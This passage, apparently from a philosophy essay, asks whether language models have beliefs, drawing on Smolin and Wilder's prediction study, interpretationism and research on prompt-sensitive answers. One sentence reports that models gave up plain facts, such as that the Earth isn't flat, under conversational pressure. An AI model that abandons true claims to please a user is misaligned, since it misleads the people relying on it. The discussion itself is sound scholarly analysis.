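Here logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z* / (1 − *z*), and β is positive, so the model acts more often as *z* rises. With the invented values α = 1.39 and β = 2, it acts 20 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.2, 50 per cent when *z* is one-third, and 80 per cent when *z* is 0.5. They estimated *z* for new cases from some of a model's answers, then used those estimates to predict its other answers.

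For the most capable models, the predictions ordered a pair of answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The weaker models' answers were much harder to predict. A second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder also fitted a rule to two areas and two ways of stating the terms. For the strongest models, it still worked well in the third area with the third way of stating the terms. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability if the prompt described a bet, but the strongest models hardly showed this effect.

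These results count against the idea that a capable model's answers are unconnected pieces of plausible text, but they don't show that it has beliefs in any richer sense. A simple program could compute a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, answer every kidney prompt by comparing the score with the threshold, and pass the test almost perfectly. An interpretationist could reply that beliefs have to guide behaviour in many areas, and that the models, unlike the program, did well in three. But all three involved single decisions about one yes-or-no fact, with prompts the researchers had written in advance. The method can't show whether the same beliefs would guide a model in situations nobody had listed. Smolin and Wilder say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

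On interpretationism, whether a model understands doesn't depend on who observes it. The view requires only that a certain interpretation *would* predict the model's behaviour, so nobody has to interpret it. Smolin and Wilder's numbers, like the entropy of Gershenson and Heylighen's system, are the same for everyone who analyses the same answers in the same way. So although interpretationism may seem to support Gershenson's claim that cognition is something we observe in a system, not something it possesses, it doesn't.

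What counts as predicting "well enough" depends on people's purposes. A hospital might demand much better predictions than a person playing Werewolf, so "has beliefs" may work like "tall", with a cut-off that depends on the conversation. There may be no answer to whether a weak model has beliefs until someone sets the cut-off. "Understand" varies more, because it can mean giving right answers, using words that refer, having beliefs, or having what Searle thought the man in the room lacked. Someone who says that a model understands kidney disease in the first sense isn't contradicting someone who denies it in the last. Once they specify the sense, the answer depends on the model and not on them. For example, when Guinzburg asked whether ChatGPT was really reading her essays, the answer was plainly no.

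### Beliefs that shift with the prompt

Some philosophers think that a model's states change too easily to be beliefs. Millière and Buckner report that Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein accept that models have internal representations but doubt that these are beliefs, because the models' answers vary with the wording of the prompt. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann add that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other states, look the same whatever the subject, and guide what the model writes. They tested programs trained to find a model's representation of truth, and these did worse than chance on negations of their training statements. The programs may therefore have found something that only correlates with truth. Models also gave up plain facts under pressure, such as that the Earth isn't flat.

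The usual reply is that people's answers shift too. Smolin and Wilder say this without having tested people, but there is evidence for it elsewhere. People rate the same examples differently a few weeks apart, and far more of them solve Wason's puzzle when it is about underage drinkers. Millière and Buckner cite research in which language models, like people, reasoned better on that puzzle and others when the content made the logical answer plausible. If such effects are not a reason to deny that people have beliefs, they are not a reason to deny that models do.

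The reply works against the argument from wording. That argument is somewhat weaker for the strongest models anyway, since Smolin and Wilder found that the three ways of stating the terms made little difference to them. The reply works less well against the effects of a long conversation, which Smolin and Wilder didn't test. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation to a model, its answers about chakras changed, but it may only have been playing a role. A person can also play a believer in chakras, but she usually has her own opinions to return to. Likewise, *z* might be an estimate that belongs to a role and not to the model, and the 16 prompts can't distinguish the two.

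A model also has no single train of thought. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and, after each piece of reasoning, asked several times for a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. A person may also reach different conclusions about the same question on different days, but she can remember the first and ask herself why she changed her mind. Separate runs of a model share their weights but not what they have just written. So it may be better to attribute a belief to a model in a particular conversation, in addition to whatever its weights make it likely to say in every conversation. Such a belief could disappear when the conversation ends, but a person with severe amnesia also loses beliefs within minutes, and we still say that he had them.
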